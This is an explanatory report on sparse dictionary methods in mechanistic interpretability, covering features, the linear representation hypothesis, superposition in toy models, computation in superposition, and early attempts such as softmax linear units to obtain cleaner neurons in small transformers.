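# Sparse dictionary methods for finding interpretable features in small transformer models

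## What a feature is, and what a small transformer computes

Sparse dictionary methods are techniques for interpreting neural networks. At any point in its computation, a network holds a list of numbers called an activation vector, and the individual numbers are often hard for a person to interpret. A sparse dictionary method rewrites this vector as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large learned set, in the hope that each direction stands for one recognisable thing, such as Korean text or legal boilerplate. These methods belong to mechanistic interpretability, a field in which researchers break trained networks into components to try to explain how they produce their outputs. Researchers developed many of the basic ideas on very small language models, where results are easiest to check.

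With units of this kind, people could read what a model is computing on a given text and check whether some property of the text affects the model's answer. They could also change the model's behaviour predictably by turning a unit up or down. *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components*, a plain-language account by the AI company Anthropic, gives monitoring and steering models from the inside as the eventual aim.

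### One token through a one-layer transformer

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token is a word or part of a word. The models in this report are transformers, and the smallest transformer with all the standard parts has one attention layer followed by one multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer. Suppose the text so far ends in "Barack".

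A lookup table, the embedding, supplies a vector for that token, which has 128 numbers in the model described below. The residual stream starts as this vector, and every layer adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own.

The attention layer is the only part of the model that moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. Its heads work in parallel. Each head computes a weight for every position up to the current one, takes the weighted average of the linearly transformed vectors at those positions, and adds the result to the residual stream at "Barack".

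The MLP layer then processes each position separately. Each of its 512 neurons multiplies the 128 numbers in the residual stream by its own weights and adds up the products and a constant. The neuron outputs this total if it is positive and zero otherwise, a rule called the rectified linear unit (ReLU). The 512 outputs, or activations, form the layer's activation vector, which the dictionary methods will decompose. Each neuron also has a fixed output vector of 128 numbers. The layer multiplies this vector by the neuron's activation and adds the result to the residual stream.

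The last component is the unembedding, a matrix that turns the residual stream into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts these scores into probabilities.

After the ReLU there is almost nothing left except addition and multiplication by fixed matrices. A course page by the Bau Lab accordingly presents a prediction as a sum of component outputs. For the one-layer model the sum is short:

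logits ≈ U·e + U·h + U·W·a

Here e is the embedding, h is what the attention heads added, a is the vector of 512 neuron activations, W holds the neurons' output vectors and U is the unembedding. The formula is approximate because it leaves out constants and layer normalisation, which re-centres and rescales the residual stream. The first term depends only on the present token, so it can only represent which tokens tend to follow which, but that is enough to predict "Obama" after "Barack".

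### The models A and B

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues built what became the standard test model for this work in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). It is a one-layer transformer with a 128-dimensional residual stream and 512 ReLU neurons, and its MLP layer has about 131,000 weights. They trained it on the Pile, a public text collection, rather than Anthropic's in-house data so that others could reproduce the experiments more easily. They used 100 billion tokens, a large amount for such a small model, because they hypothesised that very long training might produce cleaner internal representations.

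They trained the model twice, with the same settings and dataset. The two copies, A and B, differ only in the random seed that fixes their starting weights. Most of the analysis concerns A, with B used for comparison, because something in A that has no counterpart in B may be an accident of one training run.

Bricken and colleagues called a one-layer transformer with an MLP layer "in some sense" "the simplest language model we profoundly don't understand". Elhage and colleagues had earlier studied a one-layer transformer with attention and no MLP. Once that model's attention weights are given, every remaining step is linear, so one can multiply the matrices together to get tables that relate tokens directly to tokens, without interpreting the vectors in between. The tables list skip-trigrams, in which an earlier token A and the present token B together make some token C more or less likely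 to come next. When Anthropic researchers tried to reproduce the tables, they found the results sensitive to details of training, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) reported that roughly 25 to 75% of skip-trigram entries were interpretable in the best runs. The method breaks down when the model has an MLP layer, because the remaining steps are no longer all linear.

The ReLU turns a neuron on or off depending on the sum of all its inputs, so no table can give the effect of one input without the others. Nor can anyone go through the layer's states one at a time. Even counting only whether each of the 512 neurons is on or off, there are 2⁵¹² conceivable patterns, about 10¹⁵⁴. Bricken and colleagues saw no way to search or enumerate such a space unless it can be broken into components that a person can understand separately.

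A small model probably represents fewer things than a large one, so a small dictionary might cover them, and small dictionaries take little compute to train and retrain. More importantly, small size makes it easier to work out how an MLP layer affects the output. In a deep transformer, whatever an early MLP layer adds to the residual stream passes through many further layers, each with its own non-linear steps. In A and B, the only MLP layer is also the last layer, so doubling the activation of a neuron, or of any combination of neurons, roughly doubles its effect on every logit, and one can calculate that effect from the weights.

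Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that the linear output that makes this model convenient also makes linear structure especially likely to appear in it. Success here is therefore weaker evidence about deeper models than it would otherwise be. They were somewhat reassured that other groups had found interpretable linear features in transformers with several layers.

### A neuron that responds to four things

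Neurons are the obvious first candidates for components. The individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special standing, because rotating its axes, and every matrix that touches it to match, would leave the model's computation unchanged. The axes of the MLP layer can't be rotated this way, because the ReLU acts on each neuron's total separately. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls such a set of axes a privileged basis and uses the word "neuron" only for axes in a privileged basis. A privileged basis makes features more likely to line up with neurons but doesn't guarantee that they will. In the early layers of the image classifier InceptionV1, many neurons clearly correspond to features, and some of them detect curves.

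In their one-layer language model, however, Bricken and colleagues found a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages with which a browser asks a server for a page) and Korean text. Strong activation alone does not tell an observer which of the four is present. Nor does the neuron's output, since it adds the same vector to the residual stream in all four cases, varying only in length. If the model predicts Korean characters after Korean text and page numbers after citations, the difference must come from other parts of the model. Setting the neuron to zero to suppress Korean could also disturb predictions on the other three kinds of text.

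A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is polysemantic, and a unit that responds to only one is monosemantic. Researchers still dispute how typical polysemantic neurons are. One suspected cause of polysemanticity is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions.

### Three things called a feature

The literature uses the word "feature" in at least three senses, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

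In one sense, a feature is a property of the input, such as the text being in Korean or the current token being part of a web address. This is the intuitive meaning and the hardest to make exact. *Toy Models* (Elhage et al.) considers three definitions. The first, any function of the input, is too broad because it includes "cat plus car", which looks like a mixture of two features, "cat" and "car". The second, any property that people understand, is too narrow because a system such as AlphaFold, which predicts how proteins fold, might depend on some chemical structure that nobody has recognised yet. The third is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. The paper adopts this one, but admits that it is slightly circular and warns against settling on any definition too early. The definition is also of limited practical use with a 512-neuron model, since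 finding out what the larger network would do means training it.

In a second sense, a feature is a direction in activation space. For models A and B, a direction is a list of 512 coefficients, one per neuron, and a neuron is the special case in which only one coefficient is non-zero. Bricken and colleagues suppose that there is a basic set of meaningful directions that combine to form more complicated ones, and they call the directions in that set features.

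The third sense is the unit of a trained dictionary, which consists of a direction and a rule that determines how active the unit is for each activation vector. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) calls this the dominant current usage and notes that other work uses the word for single neurons or circuit nodes. Some papers avoid the ambiguity by calling the dictionary's unit a latent. The glossary of *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) reserves "feature" for a true but unknown property of a data point. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) likewise distinguishes latents, which the dictionary learns, from features of the data.

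A true feature is a property that the model itself represents, if such properties exist. A learned feature is a unit of a trained dictionary. The main dictionary that Bricken and colleagues trained on model A, called A/1, has 4,096 learned features. They chose that number, eight for every neuron, so it doesn't depend on what the model contains. Experiments are needed to test whether a given unit matches a true feature. Bricken and colleagues said they were agnostic about whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

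### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is the assumption that connects properties of a text to directions in a 512-dimensional space. *Toy Models* (Elhage et al.) stated it as the idea that features correspond to directions. Chris Olah, a co-author, later wrote in Anthropic's July 2024 update that this wording conflated two ideas, that a feature is one-dimensional and that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense. Olah thought the second mattered far more. A feature such as the day of the week might occupy a circle in a plane rather than a line, and most interpretability methods could adapt to that. If features did not behave linearly, much of the theory would need rebuilding.

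Linear behaviour comes to two claims. The first is that features add: when two are present, the activation vector is the sum of the vectors for each. The second is that intensity scales the vector, so a feature that is present more strongly contributes a longer vector with the same direction. For one-dimensional features, both fit into one formula, which Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, give in nearly this form:

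a ≈ x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + x₃w₃ + …

Each w is the direction of one feature, and each x says how strongly that feature is present in the text at hand.

Suppose a layer has only two neurons, and Korean text has the direction (2, 1) and citations the direction (1, 2). Korean text alone produces the activations (2, 1), and Korean text with a citation produces (3, 3). If the Korean feature is twice as intense and there is no citation, the activations are (4, 2). Both neurons are active in all three cases, so both are polysemantic and neither is much use alone. Together, however, they determine the intensity of each feature exactly. If the activations are (a, b), the intensity of Korean is (2a − b)/3 and the intensity of citations is (2b − a)/3. There is no superposition here, since the layer has two dimensions for two features. The neurons are hard to interpret only because the feature directions do not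 line up with them.

Under the hypothesis, only the last step, from the intensities to the activation vector, has to be linear. Recognising Korean or sarcasm in the text may take any amount of non-linear computation. The second claim does rule out some representations. Prieto and colleagues consider a direction along which a model stores the cosine of an angle. Doubling that number doesn't give more of the same thing, because the result is either the cosine of a different angle or a value no cosine can take.

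There is a decent theoretical reason to expect linear representations. A neuron starts by taking a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can pick out a property in one step if the previous layer represents that property as a direction. A property stored nonlinearly would need extra layers to recover. Linear representations are therefore efficient for a network, but a particular network may not have learned them.

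The best-known evidence for linear representations is arithmetic on word embeddings, in which the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lands near "queen". Such arithmetic works inconsistently. According to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026), GloVe, a widely used set of embeddings, solved 75% of these analogies on one test but fewer than 30% on a larger one. The survey also describes linear probes, simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of activations, trained on a model that had learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. Probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were right only 62 to 75% of the time, which suggested that the representation was non-linear. But probes for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent were right 99% of the time.

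The answer therefore depends on what one takes the features to be, as *Toy Models* had already noted. This makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because after any failure a defender can say that the researchers looked for the wrong features. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linearity is well defined only if it specifies the model, the place in the model, the feature and the dataset. They also repeat a distinction between a strong form of the hypothesis, in which all features are linear, and a weak form, in which some are. The strong form is easy to test, but the weak form is very hard to falsify. Dictionary methods need a claim between these two, that enough of what a layer represents is linear for a sum of directions to account for most of its activation vector.

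Researchers have not agreed on one wording of the linear representation hypothesis. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that it is not a single claim. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, divide it differently, into the claim that features are linearly embedded in the activations and the claim that a linear readout can recover them. Both claims hold in the two-neuron example, where the readout is exact. If a third feature is added that can vary independently of the other two, the activations are still a sum of directions, but no linear readout can recover all three intensities exactly from two numbers.

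## Superposition: more features than dimensions

A layer with two neurons that represents three independent features is in superposition. Elhage and colleagues, in *Toy Models of Superposition*, use the word for any linear representation with more features than dimensions. If the feature directions are the columns of a matrix W, then WᵀW contains the dot products between them. With more features than dimensions, WᵀW has no inverse, so an exact linear readout is impossible. Prieto and colleagues also require that some decoder, linear or not, can recover each feature with little error. Without this requirement, a layer that added up a thousand features on one neuron would count, even though it would lose almost all information about them.

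The dot product of two directions of length 1 is their overlap, which is zero at right angles. Suppose that one feature is active with intensity 1 and a second is absent. Reading the second by taking the dot product with its direction gives the overlap instead of zero, and this error is interference. (Overlaps also leave unwanted entries in the weights that link features to next-token scores.)

Interference between features can be small because the number of nearly perpendicular directions in a space grows exponentially with its dimension. A 512-dimensional space has room for only 512 perpendicular directions, but two random directions in it typically overlap by only about 0.04. Small errors still add up if many features are active together, so superposition depends on sparsity, meaning that each feature is absent from most tokens. Elhage and colleagues use themselves as an example of sparse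 features, since language models had learned about several of them even though their names presumably occur less than once in a million tokens.

### Superposition and polysemanticity

Superposition in an MLP layer guarantees polysemantic neurons, because if the layer represents more features than it has neurons, at least one neuron must take part in representing two or more features. Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition.

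A neuron can respond to several features even when the layer has no more features than neurons. This happens in the layer where Korean text and citations share two neurons, because the features don't align with individual neurons. It can also happen when a layer computes the product of two quantities x and y from the identity xy = [(x + y)² − (x − y)²]/4. Some neurons respond to x + y and others to x − y, so each responds to changes in either x or y, although the layer represents only two quantities.

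Non-linear codes can also make neurons polysemantic. Elhage and colleagues describe a way to pack two numbers between 0 and 1 into one by rounding x down to a coarse step and using y for the finer digits, so that 0.7 and 0.4 become 0.74. A neuron with that activation depends on both numbers, but neither number has its own direction. They doubt that models use such codes widely. In a more extreme case, a network might store memorised passages with no recognisable features. Four neurons that are either on or off have sixteen patterns, enough to label sixteen passages. Each neuron is on for eight passages that may have nothing in common, and adding two patterns does not produce a representation of both passages.

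Bricken and colleagues give a reason why training might favour a polysemantic neuron even without superposition. For example, a model might have a single on-off neuron to distinguish four equally common situations, A to D, which never occur together and are each followed by a different token. If the neuron responds only to A, the model predicts perfectly after A but otherwise splits its probability evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of about 0.82. If the neuron responds to both A and B, the model always splits its probability evenly between two tokens, and the average loss is about 0.69.

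Superposition can occur in the residual stream, which has no neurons in the strict sense and therefore no polysemantic ones. A neuron that responds to four unrelated kinds of text is consistent with superposition but doesn't prove it, and in 2026 some researchers argued that MLP neurons are not in superposition at all.

### The toy model

Nobody has a list of the true features of a real language model, so Elhage and colleagues built a network for which they chose the features themselves. The input x is a list of n numbers, one for each feature. Each number is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and rebuilds the list from them:

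h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of W, written Wᵢ, is the direction of feature i in the m-dimensional middle layer. The output for that feature is the dot product of h with the same direction, plus a constant bᵢ called the bias, or zero if the total is negative. Training adjusts W and b to minimise the average of

L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

over many inputs. The importance Iᵢ stands for how much a feature would help a real model to predict. The middle layer has no ReLU of its own, so it resembles the residual stream more than an MLP layer.

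One experiment had 20 features and five dimensions, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. When all the features were always active, the network used one dimension for each of the five most important features and did not represent the other fifteen. At higher sparsity, it also represented some of the less important features, at first in pairs with exactly opposite directions. The most important features kept their own dimensions until sparsity was very high, when they too overlapped with others. A linear version, the same network without the ReLU, represented only the top five features at every sparsity.

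The loss shows why the ReLU matters. For inputs in which a single feature is active, at intensity 1, it comes to

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ)²

The sum on the left falls as the network represents more features, and the sum on the right is the loss from interference. In a linear network, an overlap adds the same loss whether it is positive or negative, and the added interference from an extra feature always cancels the benefit of representing it. With the ReLU, a negative overlap adds no loss as long as only one feature is active, and a slightly negative bias removes the effect of small positive overlaps too.

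The smallest case has two features and one dimension. The network can keep one feature and drop the other, or keep both by giving them the weights 1 and −1. The middle layer then holds x₁ − x₂, where a positive value indicates the first feature and a negative value the second. Errors arise only when both are active. If the features are equally important and each is active with probability p, sharing the dimension gives an average loss of p²/3. Dropping one feature and always outputting its average value gives an average loss of p/3 − p²/4. The two losses are equal at p = 4/7. At p = 0.01, the loss from sharing is about a hundredth of the loss from dropping.

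As p falls past the crossing point, the better of these two solutions switches abruptly. Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change, by analogy with ice melting. They trained ten networks at each of many combinations of sparsity and relative importance, and found sharp boundaries between the regions where networks ignore the extra feature, store it in superposition, and give it the whole dimension.

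Other researchers replicated these results, with some qualifications. In a comment published with the paper by Elhage and colleagues, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case exactly without the bias. When both features are common and important, he found an additional solution in which they have nearly the same weight. He also found that the best weights sometimes change smoothly as sparsity varies. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, found that the boundaries looked quite different with other activation functions. Superposition is therefore a more robust result than the exact position or sharpness of its boundaries. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) studies the same network with equally important features. It distinguishes partial representation, in which some features overlap and the network drops the rest, from full representation, in which every feature has a direction.

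### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues studied a model with five features of unequal importance and only two dimensions. At 80% sparsity, the model represented four of the features as two opposite pairs and left out the fifth. At 90% sparsity, it represented all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

The directions, numbered 1 to 5 around a regular pentagon, each have length 1. Neighbours are 72 degrees apart and overlap by cos 72° = 0.309. Non-neighbours are 144 degrees apart and overlap by cos 144° = −0.809. A bias of −0.309 is just enough to cancel the interference between neighbours. If every active feature has intensity 1, the outputs are as follows.

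| Active features | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.691 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 (neighbours) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 (not neighbours) | 0 | 0.309 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When one feature is active, the network identifies it correctly but gives it an intensity of only 1 − 0.309 = 0.691. When two neighbouring features are active, each has the correct output of 1 + 0.309 − 0.309 = 1. When two features that are not neighbours are active, both outputs are zero, because 1 − 0.809 − 0.309 is negative and the ReLU sets it to zero. Feature 2, which lies between them and is inactive, receives 0.309 from each and has an output of 0.309 after the bias.

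In this last case, the sum of directions 1 and 3 is 0.618 times direction 2, so the middle layer holds the same two numbers as if feature 2 alone were active at intensity 0.618. No decoder can distinguish the two possibilities from those numbers, and an observer who looks for the explanation with the fewest active features will wrongly choose feature 2 alone.

Trained networks partly offset the understated intensity by using longer vectors. A length of about 1.203 and a bias of −0.447 would restore a single active feature to exactly 1. Two active neighbours would come out at 1.447 each, while two active features that are not neighbours would still both come out at 0.

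These errors matter more when features are often active together. If each of the five is active independently with probability 0.01, two or more are active on only about 0.1% of inputs, compared with about 47% if the probability is 0.3. Half of the ten possible pairs are not neighbours, so the pentagon would often fail at a probability of 0.3. At 0.01, it fits three extra features with very little error.

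The pentagon is one of several regular shapes that appeared. Elhage and colleagues measured what fraction of a dimension each feature has to itself:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

Here Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length 1, and the sum includes feature i itself. For the pentagon this gives 1/(1 + 2 × 0.309² + 2 × 0.809²) = 2/5. In networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the values clustered at 3/4, 2/3, 1/2, 2/5 and 3/8. These correspond to tetrahedra, triangles, opposite pairs, pentagons and square antiprisms, each in its own small subspace at right angles to the others. Opposite pairs were the best arrangement over a wide range of sparsities.

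The shapes deform when the features are not all alike. In the five-feature case, making one feature rarer moved the other features' directions towards it. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, the best solution represented the other four as two opposite pairs and left out the rare one. The paper describes some of this structure as "too elegant to be true" and suggests that it may be partly peculiar to the toy model. It predicts that superposition will carry over to real networks but expresses much less confidence that the geometry will.

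### Compressed sensing

Compressed sensing studies how to recover a long list of numbers from a short list of weighted sums. This is impossible in general, because infinitely many long lists produce the same short one. It becomes possible if nearly all the entries are zero and the weights are suitable, since then usually only one sufficiently sparse list fits. For n entries of which at most k are non-zero, the number of sums must be at least proportional to k log(n/k). With 4,096 entries and ten of them non-zero, that is about 60 sums, before a constant factor, compared with 4,096 if any number of entries could be non-zero.

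Elhage and colleagues use this bound as a ceiling on superposition. If each feature is active with a fixed probability, the ceiling on the number of features grows only in proportion to the number of dimensions, because adding features also raises the number active at once. The number of nearly perpendicular directions, by contrast, grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The ceiling rises steeply with sparsity, increasing nearly sevenfold when the probability falls from 1% to 0.1%.

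Sparsity makes recovery possible, but Bricken and colleagues point out that the exact problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. Trying every possible set of active features would take too long, because there are more than 10²⁹ ways to choose ten features out of 4,096. Practical algorithms therefore use approximations or greedy searches.

A neural network layer can do far less computation than a long search to recover features. The toy model reads its features with one matrix multiplication and one ReLU, so it can't use every arrangement that such a search could decode. In compressed sensing the weights of the sums are also known, whereas a researcher studying a real language model has only the activation vectors and must find the feature directions as well as the feature values.

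### Even spreading and clustering

In the toy model with independent features, interference pushes feature directions apart, so they end up roughly evenly spaced. Bricken and colleagues expected something similar in their one-layer transformer and later named this expectation the isotropic superposition model. In their 2023 results, the learned features instead formed dense groups of related directions with small angles between them.

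For example, one learned feature responds to single digits in Base64 strings, which encode binary data as letters and digits, and another responds mainly to letters. Both raise the scores of almost the same next tokens, but the digit feature gives much lower scores to digits. This is because the tokeniser would have merged two adjacent digits into one token, so a lone digit is rarely followed by another. Bricken and colleagues suspect that such features group together mainly because they have similar effects on the output. Features that raise the same tokens can use many of the same neurons, and confusing them does little harm because the predictions barely differ. The original toy model had no such output effects, since its features affected only their own reconstruction.

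They also considered correlation, the tendency of some features to be active together. Elhage and colleagues had tested this with pairs of features that were always active at the same time. The network placed each pair at right angles if there was room and side by side otherwise. When the features were less sparse, it merged the pair into a single direction. Placing them side by side is a good second choice because, as in the pentagon, neighbours reinforce each other while features further apart cancel.

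Prieto and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with correlations taken from real text. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words occurred in a Wikipedia passage, and the network had the same form as the original toy model. With 200 dimensions, the word directions formed clusters such as sports terms and proper names. The clusters weakened with 800 dimensions and reappeared when the researchers added weight decay, a training penalty on large weights.

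Interference can be useful in these networks. "December" and "Christmas" often occur in the same passage, so one is evidence for the other, and an overlap between their directions adds that evidence to the output. Similarly, the network reconstructed "Beatles" very poorly when it was the only input word, but surrounding words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the test passages that contained it. The ReLU and a negative bias limit false positives when similar words appear without "Beatles".

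Clustered directions also need smaller weights. Storing each feature separately and filtering out the interference requires every direction to have a length of about 1, so the squared weights add up to roughly the number of features. If the network instead relies on a few broad patterns of words that occur together, the total is only about the number of dimensions. Weight decay penalizes this total, so it favors clustered directions.

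The network used by Prieto and colleagues only reconstructs its input and does not predict the next token, so correlation alone can make features cluster, even without similar effects on predictions. Similar effects, the explanation Bricken and colleagues preferred, could still contribute in a language model. Words that occur together often call for similar continuations, so the two causes would be hard to separate. Prieto and colleagues also found the months of the year arranged in order around a circle, which bears on whether some features are curves or surfaces rather than single directions.

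### Storing features and computing with them

The networks described above take in features, squeeze them into fewer dimensions and read them out again. An MLP layer must also compute new features from old ones. Computation in superposition means computing more non-linear functions than there are neurons, and it is harder to analyse than storage. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) notes that the interference between stored features is just their dot product, but non-linear steps add further interference that researchers do not fully understand.

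Elhage and colleagues trained a network with 40 neurons to compute the absolute value of each of 100 features. Without superposition, this takes two neurons per feature, one for positive values and one for negative values, so 40 neurons could handle only 20 features. When the features were sparse enough, the network computed useful approximations for more features than it had neurons. At intermediate sparsity, the neurons for the most important features tended to be monosemantic, while others were highly polysemantic. Many neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for several others, so they would look monosemantic if one examined only their strongest activations.

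Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, studied a harder task. Given m features that are either present or absent, the layer must compute for every pair whether both are present. One neuron can do this for one pair, because ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise, but using one neuron per pair would take 499,500 neurons for 1,000 features.

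The construction connects each neuron to a random subset of the features, and the neuron is active if at least two of them are present. To check whether a particular pair of features is present, one averages the activations of the neurons whose subsets contain both. If both features are present, all of these neurons are active. If only one is present, a neuron is active only when its subset includes another feature that is present. This happens rarely when few features are present at a time, so the average stays near zero. When the number of features, m, is large, the number of neurons needed grows more slowly than m, even if the inputs are already in superposition. The proof covers only yes-or-no features and gives little information about small networks.

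The limit on computing features in superposition is tighter than the limit on storing them. Adler and Shavit, in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved that for a broad class of problems, including such pairwise operations, computing m′ features takes at least on the order of √(m′ log m′) neurons. A layer with d neurons can therefore compute at most on the order of d² features of this kind, while the number of nearly perpendicular directions available for storage grows exponentially with d.

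It is less certain that training finds such solutions than that they exist. One toy model seemed to compute the ReLU of 100 inputs with only 50 neurons. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traced the model's advantage to an accidental mixing of the inputs in the training targets, and the advantage disappeared when the researchers removed it.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, trained a corrected version in which each input was non-zero 2% of the time. When they minimised squared error, the network computed half of the functions perfectly and ignored the rest. When they minimised the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors more heavily, it computed all 100 about equally well. Each feature used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served ten to twelve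 features. When they moved the activation values produced by one feature onto the neurons of another, the network's strongest output switched to the other feature every time.

The absolute-value network used superposition under squared error, but unlike the 50-neuron network, it had a ReLU at the output to remove negative interference. Small differences in design can evidently decide whether a network uses superposition. Language-model training minimises the cross-entropy of next-token predictions rather than either of these errors, so the toy results don't show how much computation in superposition a transformer's MLP layer learns.

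## Early attempts that failed: clean neurons by design and classical dictionary learning

*Toy Models of Superposition*, by Elhage and colleagues, describes three strategies for dealing with superposition when interpreting a model. The first is to train a model without superposition, so that each neuron stands for one feature. The second is dictionary learning, which finds the directions of a model's features after training, without changing the model. The third is to train a model with less superposition and then decompose what remains.

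*Toy Models of Superposition* predicted that models without superposition would be possible but would perform worse. Superposition disappeared from its toy networks when training included an L1 penalty, a term proportional to the total size of the activations, but the loss rose because the networks dropped their less important features. Language models have a great many rare features that they could lose in the same way. Dictionary learning does not harm the model, but it makes decoding the features much harder. The two approaches could be combined by slightly reducing superposition during training and then applying dictionary learning. Training settles near the amount of superposition that minimises the loss, and small changes near a minimum barely affect the loss, so a slight reduction should raise it very little.

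Anthropic researchers explored all three approaches. By 2023, Bricken and colleagues had concluded that training clean models was not viable and that standard dictionary learning methods had serious problems with overfitting.

### Softmax linear units

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to get cleaner neurons by changing the activation function of the MLP layer. A ReLU acts on each neuron separately. The softmax linear unit, or SoLU, makes the neurons compete:

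SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

The softmax turns the neurons' totals into positive fractions that add up to 1, with most of that sum going to the largest totals. Each total is then multiplied by its fraction. In a layer of four neurons, this leaves the input (4, 0, 0, 0) nearly unchanged, at about (3.8, 0, 0, 0). The input (2, 2, 2, 2) has the same length but becomes (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), a quarter of its former length. The layer therefore weakens features spread over many neurons far more than features that line up with one.

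SoLU alone seemed to make neurons much more interpretable, but the models performed only as well as ordinary models 30 to 50% smaller. Adding a layer normalisation step after SoLU removed this performance penalty. The resulting models, which ranged from one layer to 64 layers (about 50 billion parameters), performed like ordinary models within about 5% of their size.

Three of the authors tested interpretability by judging 60 random neurons from each model, without knowing which kind of model each neuron came from. For each neuron, they looked at about 20 text snippets that strongly activated it and took a minute or two to decide whether a single rule explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. In models of one to 40 layers, about 35% of ordinary neurons and 60% of SoLU neurons passed. In the 64-layer models, 33% and 42% passed. A 16-layer model with the extra normalisation but no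 SoLU scored about halfway between the ordinary and SoLU models, so part of the gain may not have come from SoLU.

The normalisation also undid some of SoLU's effect. It divides a layer's activations by their standard deviation, so their overall size no longer matters, and a feature that SoLU had shrunk grows back. Elhage and colleagues suspected that the model was using this to keep features in superposition, in small activations that nobody was examining. One of them sorted about a thousand text examples for a neuron that responds to "left" and "right". Weak activations came from unrelated text far more often after the normalisation than before it. He found the difference striking, though the check was informal and unblinded. They also took the recovery in performance as circumstantial evidence for superposition, since the model did better once it could superpose features again.

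They later added a caveat to the paper that weakens the headline result. Strong activations show only whether a neuron is monosemantic when strongly active, and further experiments made them doubt that this is good evidence about the rest of the neuron's range, especially when the design itself favours clean large activations. The rise from 35 to 60% is therefore in the share of neurons that look interpretable when strongly active. Bricken and colleagues later judged that SoLU may have made some neurons more interpretable and others even less so.

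### Clean solutions at no extra loss

Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, looked for cleaner solutions that training could reach without changing the architecture. In their main task, a compressed sensing problem, a fixed random matrix compressed 512 features, about eight of them active at a time, into 64 numbers. A network with 1,024 ReLU neurons was trained with squared error loss to recover the original 512 values.

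Because the researchers had made the features themselves, they could measure how clean each neuron was. They activated each feature in turn and divided the neuron's largest response by the sum of all its responses. They called a neuron monosemantic if this ratio was above 0.999.

Networks trained at different learning rates reached the same loss but had very different neurons. At low learning rates, many neurons responded to a large fraction of the features. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron and five had two.

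The monosemantic neurons had negative biases, which probably help to filter out interference from other features. Jermyn and colleagues therefore tried starting every bias at about −1. No neuron is active at that point and the network can't learn, so they let the biases decay slowly towards zero until neurons began to activate. Networks trained this way ended up with roughly one monosemantic neuron per feature at every learning rate, and did about as well as networks trained with an L1 penalty on the activations. However, they still had a group of about 65 highly polysemantic neurons, which together made a linear adjustment to the output.

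The cleaner networks had lower loss than the others only when the layer had more neurons than there were features. With 256 to 512 neurons, their loss was slightly higher. Extra neurons require more compute, so the researchers tried to reduce the compute per neuron by keeping only a fixed, random set of connections. Removing even a modest share of the connections raised the loss so much that fully connected layers did better for the same compute.

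The exact tie in loss disappeared when the network had to compute absolute values instead. The cleaner solutions then had lower loss, but starting with negative biases no longer reliably led to them. Bricken and colleagues reported that later work on more realistic tasks suggested the tie was specific to the original task.

### One active neuron at a time

Bricken and colleagues also tested the extreme case of sparse activations, models in which only one neuron can be active at a time. This rules out superposition, because a layer can't spread a feature over several neurons if only one is active, but individual neurons were still polysemantic.

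Their explanation is the example of one on-off neuron shared among four equally common situations, A to D. The neuron has two states, so the model can make only two different predictions. Cross-entropy loss is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If one state of the neuron covers k equally common situations, the best prediction gives each of their tokens a probability of 1/k, and the loss in that state is ln k. The average losses are therefore:

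- on for A only: ¼ ln 1 + ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82
- on for A or B: ½ ln 2 + ½ ln 2 = ln 2 ≈ 0.69

Without the neuron, the loss would be ln 4, or about 1.39. The neuron lowers it by the entropy of its own state, which is the information gained by knowing whether it is on or off. This entropy is greatest when the neuron is on half the time. A neuron reserved for one rare feature, present on one token in a thousand, is nearly always off and can lower the average loss by at most 0.008.

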